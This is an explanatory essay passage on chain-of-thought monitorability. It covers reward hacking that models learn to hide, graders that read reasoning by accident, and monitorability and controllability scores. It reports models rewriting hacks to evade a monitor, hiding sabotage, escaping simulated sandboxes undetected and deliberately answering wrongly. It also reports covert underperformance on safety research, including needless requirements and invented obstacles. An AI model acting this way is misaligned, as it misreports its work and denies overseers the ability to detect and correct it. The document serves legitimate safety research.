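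Ideally, developers would stop training just before accepted cheating starts to rise. Baker and colleagues could locate that point because they had built a separate test for cheating. Developers who train a model on thousands of varied tasks have no such test for most of them. They would have only the monitor's results, which would indicate that cheating had become rare.

The experiment probably makes evading oversight look easier than it is. The monitor could not see the agent's actions, where an edited test would be obvious. The hack was also so simple that the agent did not need to write out a plan for it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have to reason openly about a complicated hack, although they expect this protection to weaken as models learn to do more without writing. However, OpenAI also used these tasks to train its leading models.

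### Selection without intent

Selection alone can produce the pattern that Baker and colleagues describe as the agent learning to hide its intent, although their wording suggests that the agent set out to deceive the monitor. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to cheat, and its text mentions the cheating in 95 of them. A developer penalises every mention, and training removes 90 of the 95 open attempts and none of the 5 silent ones, leaving 5 of each. Cheating has fallen by 90 per cent, but the proportion that the monitor detects has fallen from 95 to 50 per cent, even though the silent attempts are unchanged and no text has become more deceptive.

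At this point the penalty has not increased undetected cheating, but the developer has lost a warning. The monitor used to raise 95 alarms, enough to make someone look for the flaw in the tests, and now it raises 5. A developer who counts alarms would also overestimate the improvement, putting it at 95 per cent instead of 90.

Further training is more dangerous, because silent cheating still earns the full reward. Suppose that the model also makes 900 honest attempts, of which one in ten passes the tests, and that cheating always passes. If open cheating now earns nothing, the rewarded attempts are 90 honest ones and 5 silent cheats. Suppose also that training makes the next round of attempts resemble the rewarded ones, in the same proportions. Silent cheats then grow from 0.5 per cent of all attempts to 5 per cent after one round, 36 per cent after two and 85 per cent after three. If p is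 the share of honest attempts that pass, each round multiplies the odds of a silent cheat, relative to an honest attempt, by

1 / p.

The odds grow tenfold each round if p is 0.1, but if p is 0.9, silent cheats would still make up less than 1 per cent of attempts after three rounds. Real training proceeds in much smaller steps, and honest attempts usually improve along the way. Still, this simple model reproduces the order of events in the experiment, an early benefit followed by a collapse. It also suggests that penalising the text does most harm where the honest solution is hard to find.

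Anthropic has tested how far repeated attempts can defeat a monitor without any training. For an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and asked the model to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by between 1 and 60 per cent, but every hack still registered as a severe issue. Anthropic then allowed up to ten rounds of five variants each and showed the model the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40 per cent of the hacks then fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against that monitor, and the result is a reason to keep to that policy.

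### Rewards that agree and rewards that conflict

In March 2026, Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah proposed a way to predict, before training, whether a reward on the chain of thought will damage it. They split the total reward into a part that depends on the text and a part that depends on the output:

R = R(text) + R(output).

The predicted effect of training on monitorability depends on how the text reward treats text that openly describes what earns the output reward. If it rewards such text, the two rewards are aligned, and training should make the text more monitorable. If it neither rewards nor penalises such text, the rewards are orthogonal, and monitorability should stay the same. If it penalises such text, the rewards are in conflict, and a model can earn both only if what it writes doesn't match what it does. Each case can be illustrated with the invented expenses model.

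| Relation | What earns the output reward | What the text reward does | Predicted monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Applying the £200 cap correctly | Rewards writing out the price per night | Rises |
| Orthogonal | Applying the £200 cap correctly | Rewards British spelling | Stays the same |
| In conflict | Approving whatever a director claims | Penalises any mention of rank | Falls |

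Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on a coin-flip task and on coding tasks. When the rewards conflicted, monitorability dropped and the rewards were harder to optimise. We would expect this difficulty on tasks where the model needs the text, since a model that is not allowed to write down its working will do worse unless it finds a substitute. A developer might therefore notice the conflict because training stalls. Baker and colleagues' experiment did not have this difficulty, because the agent could edit a test without writing about it first.

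That experiment also shows that two rewards can agree on some problems and conflict on others. When the agent can solve a problem, a genuine solution passes the tests and avoids the text penalty, so both rewards favour honest work. When it cannot, it can pass only by cheating, and the text penalty then favours cheating without revealing it in the text. This would explain why the penalised agent produced both more genuine solutions and more undetected hacks.

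The distinction helps reconcile that result with older research on process supervision, which rewards a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier studies generally agree that process supervision makes models safer and easier to interpret, whether or not it makes them more capable. One organisation promoted it as "safety by construction". A correct step in a mathematics problem usually helps to reach the correct answer, so the rewards for the step and the answer are aligned. Using a monitor to penalise talk of cheating is also process supervision, but that penalty can conflict with the reward for passing the tests.

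The framework assumes that the text is transparent to begin with. This was roughly true for the coding hacks, since the chain-of-thought monitor caught 95 per cent of them, but it is not true in general. In Chen and colleagues' hint test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned only 25 per cent of the hints that had changed its answer. If the text in the earlier calculation had mentioned the cheating in only 40 of the 100 attempts, an equally effective penalty would remove 38 of those 40. Cheating would fall by only 38 per cent, and the detection rate would fall from 40 to about 3 per cent.

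The framework is also hard to apply when the text is opaque, because nobody can tell whether two rewards conflict without knowing what the model does to earn the output reward. If the expenses model has learnt to favour directors and its developer doesn't know, the developer would classify a bonus for writing out the price per night as aligned, but the bonus would produce more sums and no information about rank. Rewarding good steps also does not necessarily tie them to the answer. The small network that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on swapped working solved most of its mazes while writing steps that did not belong to any of them.

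### Pressure that nobody aimed at the text

Training can change the chain of thought even when the reward doesn't depend on it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) trained language models on simple artificial tasks and penalised them for mentioning in the final output that they had completed the task by cheating in a certain way. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, even when the penalised property was relevant to completing the task. Here R(text) is zero, so a developer could not have predicted the effect by sorting the rewards into aligned and conflicting pairs.

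Rohin Shah had reservations about the result because the hack required little or no reasoning and the model practised a single task, so it could learn habits specific to that task. lukemarks and colleagues describe the results as early but suspect that training against an output monitor would have the same effect in more realistic settings. One proposed remedy is to give a model separate vocabularies for its reasoning and its answers, which should reduce the spillover between them.

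The spillover may already matter in commercial models. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to training on outputs, since Claude models do not distinguish strongly between the chain of thought and the answer, and sometimes reason in the answer. He thinks such training mostly makes a model less likely to write down its reasoning when it does not need to, and does less to improve what the model can do without writing. If he is right, this pressure affects text about simple decisions more than text about long plans.

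Developers also train new models on text from old ones. Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models in the first stages of training Mythos Preview. Those models had learnt from even earlier ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of saying less could pass from model to model long after the developer had removed the original incentive. Filters that could read the chain of thought had also screened some of the transcripts.

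Even careful use of a monitor exerts some selection pressure. When Baker and colleagues' monitor flagged a hack during the leading model's training, the team fixed the flaw that allowed it. Flaws that led only to hacks that did not show in the model's reasoning stayed in place, so training could keep rewarding those hacks. The researchers had found no sign of this effect, which should be much weaker than that of a penalty in the reward. Other indirect pressures they say may matter include a penalty on long reasoning and users' choices between two answers after seeing a summary of how the model reached each one.

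Anthropic tries to limit this selection by keeping the monitor separate from the repair. If the monitor reveals a problem, the company builds a separate, simple test that recreates it and judges possible remedies by that test. The training data for the remedy come from a third source that resembles neither the monitor nor the test. The monitor still influences which problems get attention, but the company doesn't tune the training to stop the monitor's alarms.

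### Graders that read the reasoning by accident

A developer whose policy is never to reward the chain of thought can still do so through a programming mistake. In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another language model, reads what the model produced and assigns the reward. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 report that the grading code for some training tasks had access to the chain of thought. The error affected about 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, which came from tasks involving graphical computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were trained with the same error. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on their ability to keep secrets.

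The company had had similar incidents before. According to Redwood Research, a separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also had access to Claude Opus 4's chains of thought, apparently because staff were unclear about whether to avoid this. Redwood's post praised OpenAI for seeming to have prevented the problem, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its graders had also had access to the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found this by building a system to detect such grading automatically and running it on past training.

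Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's investigation into whether the mistake had done any harm. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as those that did not. OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that a substantial effect was unlikely, and estimated that the investigation removed 80 per cent of the added concern about deploying the models.

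The remaining concern is about effects too small for these measurements but large enough to matter over a huge training run. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning may disagree 3 per cent of the time simply because their instructions differ in wording. Against that background, OpenAI could not have noticed a grader that the reasoning swayed in 1 per cent of cases. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the whole run comprised ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, then

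0.01 × 0.015 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1.5 billion

tokens would have come under pressure from a grader that reacted to the reasoning.

The reviewer worries mainly that training could teach the model to stop mentioning a power-seeking goal without changing anything else in its text. This could happen if, for example, the model admitted to such a goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts and the grader penalised it only for the admission. Such cases would make up 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts overall, too few for their loss to change a general monitorability score. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3 per cent that the training suppressed such admissions. Even then, the text would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but the developer would have lost earlier evidence of the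 model's goal.

OpenAI also deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident, in a set of experiments. In all but one, the pressure covered more samples than in any released model, and the text did not change substantially. Sounding confident is probably close to orthogonal to getting the answer right, so the framework would predict little loss of monitorability even if the style had changed. The reviewer notes that properties may respond to pressure at different speeds and would like the experiments repeated with rare admissions of bad motives.

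Errors on this scale are not hard to find. Redwood suggests reading the exact input to the grader for 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8 per cent of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98 per cent. The chance falls to 78 per cent if 1.5 per cent of episodes are exposed, and to 1 per cent if 0.01 per cent are. A more thorough check is to alter only the chain of thought in many episodes and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a few hours' work would have revealed Anthropic's error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that one person could have developed a process in a couple of weeks to catch most errors of this kind in advance.

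### What it costs to leave the text alone

Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought and accept the drawbacks, which they call a monitorability tax. In their experiment, the penalised agent solved more problems honestly, a gain that developers give up if they leave the text alone. The tax can also include higher running costs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes how a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power per answer.

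Reading the text also takes computing power. OpenAI extended monitoring to much more of its models' activity after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that this adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models covered. The estimate includes both classifiers that inspect activations at every token and automated investigators that read the reasoning and actions when a classifier raises a concern, so it does not isolate the computing used to read chains of thought.

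Hiding the chain of thought from graders, a practice OpenAI described in September 2026, removes the direct pressure on it. This takes little computing, but the developer can no longer use the reward to correct bad reasoning. Pressure can also still spread from the outputs or from older models' transcripts. The Redwood reviewer thinks both sources could easily matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading did, and warns activists and companies against focusing too much on the graders.

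A related measure is to hide the raw text from users. A company that shows reasoning to the public has a reason to make it inoffensive, and a model deciding whether to refuse a dangerous request may write down some of the information it should withhold. Baker and colleagues propose that a separate model write a summary for users, so that the original can stay unchanged. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, does not recommend in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies publish internal chains of thought. Keeping the text private protects it but also prevents outside researchers from testing it.

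The brief recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer designs that need written text for long reasoning. It also recommends that they publish monitorability scores and sometimes give up a small gain in capability to protect readable reasoning. The recommendations are not binding, and the Frontier Model Forum says other considerations may override them. It gives the example of process supervision, which might be worth using even if it made the text less monitorable.

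Training on the text is easiest to justify when a developer can check that the reward for the text agrees with the reward for the answer. In a proof or a calculation, a program can often verify the steps, and better steps lead to better answers. Baker and colleagues suggest supervising only part of the chain of thought and leaving the rest free for monitoring. They also say that if a general measure of cheating existed, developers could train against a monitor and stop before the model learned to conceal its cheating. Both proposals depend on knowledge that is hard to obtain in ordinary training. The developers who wrote the coding tasks meant the tests to reward working code, and until the model found flaws in the tests, they would have said that penalising talk of cheating served the same aim.

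Another option is to remove the reward that creates the conflict. After early users saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such actions. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so they did not reward a more covert version of the same behaviour. This training targeted actions, but the same approach could work for text. If the expenses model received no reward for approving directors' claims, penalising it for mentioning rank would not train it to favour directors silently. The approach is less useful for teaching a model to finish difficult work honestly, since that requires some reward for finishing.

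Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these policies a developer follows. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reports that many developers of open-weight models do not state how much pressure they put on the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman want companies to report four measures: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the text reveals beyond the actions. Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

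thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to training data, records of training interventions and unreleased models. The team will assess whether training gave the models any incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information from them, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

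## What tests of frontier models recorded in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now measure how well monitors can read the newest models. The results were fairly reassuring in 2025, but by the end of 2026 both organisations were reporting that frontier models had become harder to monitor.

### A score for monitorability

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model did. In tests OpenAI published in December 2025, Guan and colleagues determined this in three ways.

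Guan and colleagues' intervention tests extend the hint experiments. In one test, they warn a model that its developer will not deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, then give it a cybersecurity question. One model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Another run also ended in a wrong answer, but its text gave no sign that the warning had mattered. The model may have left out its motive, or it may not have known the answer. Suppose a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong without the warning and 60 wrong with it. If the warning never turns a wrong answer into a right one, it explains 40 of the 60 errors, but nobody can tell which 40. Guan and colleagues therefore compare how often the monitor reports an influence in runs with and without the warning. In both cases, they tell the monitor that the model received the warning, so that the monitor can't use its instructions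 to tell the runs apart.

Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to the solution. If a problem can be solved only with the Chinese remainder theorem, a model that solves it must have used the theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence that it did. Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can label directly. For example, a model that passes the tests in an impossible coding task must have tampered with something, and the monitor has to detect the tampering.

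The score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. If a monitor of the invented expenses model flags 80 of 100 claims that rank influenced and clears 810 of 900 that it did not, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

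Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² over the more common F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because F1 depends on how often a model misbehaves. If 90 per cent of cases are positive, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of about 0.95 but a g-mean² of 0. A monitor with a TPR and TNR of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99 if half the cases are positive, but only about 0.17 if one in a thousand is. Its g-mean² is 0.98 both times, so the measure can be used to compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does. But g-mean² doesn't show how many of a monitor's alarms are false. At one positive case in a thousand, this monitor would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

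### Longer reasoning, more training, larger models

When GPT-5 Thinking was the monitor, scores generally rose as the chain of thought got longer. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the actions and the final answer, and a monitor that read everything usually did best. Guan and colleagues judged most frontier models to be fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. They doubted that developers could rely on a monitor that had only actions or a short chain of thought, because its scores were low.

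Reinforcement learning did not materially lower the scores, even at the largest scale OpenAI had reached. To check that the tests could detect a decline, Guan and colleagues also trained models with a reward that acted directly on the chain of thought, and those models' scores fell. Model size affected the scores through the length of the chain of thought, because a smaller model has to reason for longer to match a larger one.

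A weak monitor also did better when it reasoned for longer, and the gain was larger when it could read the model's chain of thought. Scores also improved when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in response. The model wrote that reasoning after its decision, and it may have been rationalisation, so the improvement shows that a text can help a monitor without being a record of how the model decided.

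### Control over the written reasoning

A monitor may do well only because the models it reads cannot yet disguise their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of CoT controllability, the ability of a model to change the form or content of its chain of thought on instruction. The models tested were bad at this, even when the researchers told them they were being monitored. Larger models had more control than smaller ones, but control fell with longer reasoning and with additional training.

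The test suite, CoT-Control, contains over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lower-case letters or add a given word to every sentence. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported very different results. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, these shares followed the instruction:

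| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared for all eight types of instruction and in all three sets of questions that OpenAI used. The company compares texts of similar length because long ones are harder to control. But Astra tends to write less than its predecessors, so it may produce 1,000 tokens only on harder questions, and its texts of that length may come from different questions than theirs. This could distort the figures somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

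Some instructions would also hinder a monitor more than others. When told to alternate capital and small letters, Astra did so throughout a physics problem, and a patient reader could still follow every step. When told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then correctly identified the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same instruction, both named their candidate answer in the chain of thought. Only avoiding the topic removes information from the chain of thought, and this question needed little more than recall.

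OpenAI is investigating why control increased, and is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. In Astra, unlike earlier models, control rose markedly during reinforcement learning, along with capability without a chain of thought. The earlier findings about training were therefore a poor guide to the next generation.

### Why monitors read less in GPT-6 Astra

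OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' suite on Astra, but the suite had changed since December. GPT-5.6 Sol had replaced GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, and new test environments had been added. The scoring of intervention tests had also changed. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had introduced a filter to make these scores less sensitive to questions where chance variation is much larger than the effect of the intervention. The system card's comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is sound because both were run on the same tests, but Astra's score should not be compared with one from 2025.

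A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on average on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, though the gap narrowed for long texts. Most of the gap came from short or empty chains of thought that left out the evidence the monitor needed. At the same medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than its predecessor and scored lower in almost every environment. A monitor that read everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths.

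In two environments the gap remained even when both models wrote at length. One of them uses health questions to test whether a patient's opinion influences the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason, as in the hint experiments where the hint changed the argument without appearing in it. Astra's final answers did mention the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the influence even when the final answer mentioned the opinion.

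A milder problem appeared in coding tasks that had no honest solution. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write plainly that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

A monitor that read only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result is only partly reassuring. In a test where the models had to smuggle confidential figures into a document, both succeeded, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid the figures less skilfully. In another environment, the difference at medium effort came mostly from two cases that the monitor missed for GPT-5.6 Sol. An aggregate score can therefore rise because a model is more open, because it is worse at hiding what it does, or because the monitor's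 verdict changed in a couple of cases.

OpenAI then tested how well Astra could evade monitoring. It gave Astra a real coding task from OpenAI's own codebase, along with instructions to commit an act of sabotage, such as disabling monitoring, and keep it hidden. The monitor did not see these instructions. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading a monitor that read only the chain of thought, especially with step-by-step guidance. Monitors with access to the actions caught far more. A monitor designed for this environment, which read everything and was allowed to raise many false alarms, missed almost none of the sabotage. The system OpenAI uses in practice ranks its alarms, and Astra sometimes avoided the top rank, which alerts the security team immediately.

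OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so when a task required written reasoning, that reasoning seemed to be visible. The argument from limited serial computation predicts this protection, but the protection covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

### The AI Security Institute's measurements

AISI reported on the same properties on 2 December 2026. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly than OpenAI does, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. AISI had warned in May that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests run since then that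 many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), including one for no-CoT capability. The researchers measured this with mathematics problems, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the model takes. In its system card, OpenAI cites the Institute's tests as suggesting growth of about an order of magnitude. OpenAI does not plan to offer users a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, but a model that can do without written steps may also skip them when reasoning is switched on.

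The Institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. This fits CoT-Control's finding that control gets harder with length. The result gives some reason to expect monitoring to work better on long tasks, as long as the model has to write at length to do them.

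In a third test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the Institute did not name, reached 32 per cent. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex operations.

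The monitor never saw any reasoning, so the sandbox result cannot show whether chains of thought have become less reliable. Monitoring actions alone, which is what developers would have left if they lost chains of thought, got worse in this setting. OpenAI's action-only scores for Astra had improved, but the two results concern different models, tasks and monitors. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

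### Indicators that are themselves proxies

On 10 November 2026, between these two reports, OpenAI published a study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the researchers linked the loss of transparency to growing capability and also to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power.

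This complicates OpenAI's earlier account. In September the company was quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain the increase in controllability, and one of its researchers attributed the fall in monitorability to capability. Both statements could still be true if architecture mainly affected how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. But if the decline depends partly on design and cost, developers could choose to limit it. A company that handles millions of requests has a reason to prefer short reasoning, and short reasoning was the main cause of Astra's lower score.

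OpenAI also cautions that monitorability and controllability are only indirect indicators of risk, because in separate tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. Monitorability tests estimate how well the chain of thought serves as a proxy for a given purpose, and controllability is a proxy for how that estimate may change.

Like any proxy, controllability can mislead once someone optimises for it. Suppose a developer released only models with low controllability and trained them to ignore instructions about their reasoning. The score would fall, but a model that left out its motives without being told to would still do so, and the developer could no longer use the score as a warning sign. The measure is more useful when nobody optimises for it, and when researchers report it alongside direct tests of whether a monitor catches specific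 misbehaviour.

The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse on some of those direct tests. OpenAI reported that it was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some cases and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi expects that chain-of-thought monitoring at OpenAI has little value where it matters, or soon will. He grants that monitors that read both reasoning and actions could still, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

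### When reading the reasoning made a monitor worse

In most published tests, more evidence helps a monitor. In the 2025 coding experiment by Baker and colleagues, access to the chain of thought raised detection from 60 to 95 per cent. A simulation by AISI gave the opposite result. GPT-6.2 Astra served as the monitor for GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) traces these figures to an OpenAI system card, which gives neither the number of records nor an explanation.

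The number of records is missing, but if the monitor read the same ones both times, there were at least 37. That is the smallest number that yields both rounded percentages, with 7 and 19 records missed. Even with only 37, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference if the records were independent. They might not be independent if the simulation produced many near-copies of a few situations.

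A bigger gap in the evidence is the rate of false alarms. A monitor that reads a reasonable-sounding explanation may flag fewer records, whether guilty or innocent. Suppose it cleared 60 per cent of the innocent records when it saw only actions and all of them when it also saw the reasoning. Its g-mean², the share of guilty records caught multiplied by the share of innocent records cleared, would be 0.81 × 0.60 = 0.49 in the first case and 0.49 × 1 = 0.49 in the second. The reasoning would then have changed the monitor's threshold without making it worse at telling guilty records from innocent ones. If the rate of false alarms stayed the same, the reasoning did make it worse at this.

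AISI warns of correlated failures, since models from one family may share blind spots. Shared blind spots alone don't explain the result, because the same monitor judged the actions correctly far more often before it read the reasoning. For the family relationship to explain it, the monitor would have to be especially likely to accept reasoning written by a related model. Repeating the test with another company's model as the monitor would be a natural way to check this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's models. AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

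Some evidence supports the simpler explanation that a plausible account can lead a monitor to dismiss a correct suspicion. In OpenAI's sabotage test, Astra presented a forbidden change as a narrow, permitted test alongside legitimate work, and a specialised monitor that read everything let it pass. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* describes research suggesting that monitoring can falter when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

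By contrast, Exame reports that researchers presented tests at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in which visible reasoning sometimes helped a monitor identify problems that it missed when it saw only the actions. The results probably conflict because the value of the reasoning to a monitor depends on the kind of misbehaviour. If a model deletes a log without permission, the action is already incriminating, and a good excuse in the reasoning can only make the monitor less suspicious. If the model deliberately answers a test question wrongly, the action looks like an honest mistake, and only the reasoning could reveal the intention. OpenAI similarly says in its system card that highly destructive actions are recognisable without a chain of thought, but that deliberate underperformance is hard to establish from actions alone.

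As a precaution, a monitor could judge the actions first and then use the reasoning only to raise its level of suspicion. In the Institute's simulation, this rule would have kept missed violations at 19 per cent or less. It would also add false alarms, because an innocent explanation could no longer clear an action that looked suspicious.

The Institute's earlier test of Astra shows that visible reasoning can add information that a model's actions don't provide. The test put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that were very hard to complete by legitimate means. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce such attacks, Astra's chain of thought always included discussion of the limits of its task, yet it still often went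 beyond them. The actions alone would not have shown whether Astra had overlooked the limits or considered them. But Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and the researchers could not tell how much this belief affected its actions.

### Good behaviour as seen by a monitor

Developers use monitors to measure how often a model misbehaves, so a less readable model can look better behaved than it is. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, objects that OpenAI relies on monitoring for key evidence of Astra's alignment, even though monitoring had become less effective.

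The objection requires the monitor to have caught a much smaller share of Astra's serious cases than of GPT-5.6 Sol's. As a rough calculation, if the monitor caught 90 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases, that model had about 81 in total. If Astra had just as many, the monitor caught only 42 per cent of them. A drop that large seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data or switching off a safeguard, which a monitor can recognise from the actions. It is more plausible for subtle misbehaviour.

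Models also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the replayed tasks, Astra showed written awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed every case where either model did so, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Removing those cases does not account for suspicion the models didn't write down. Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version of Astra for three days, found written awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Exame reports that in another OpenAI study, from November, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real Codex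 sessions examined.

Most of the evidence for monitor evasion comes from models that researchers had told to evade, which leaves open whether models would do so on their own. Zvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's researchers noticed that, on work related to AI safety, Astra added needless requirements, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

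To test the suspicion, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks with two framings. The model completed about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as capabilities work. Instructing the model to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown the effect.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said that the company had no evidence of a strategy. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. The chain of thought partly supports this, since a brief ethical doubt often appeared there before the poor work. A monitor could learn to treat such doubts, like the invented excuse about the trade fair, as a warning, even though they do not state a decision. Researchers found the pattern only after comparing results under the two framings, and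 someone reading a single session would have had no reason to look for it.

### What the records of the Hugging Face attack revealed

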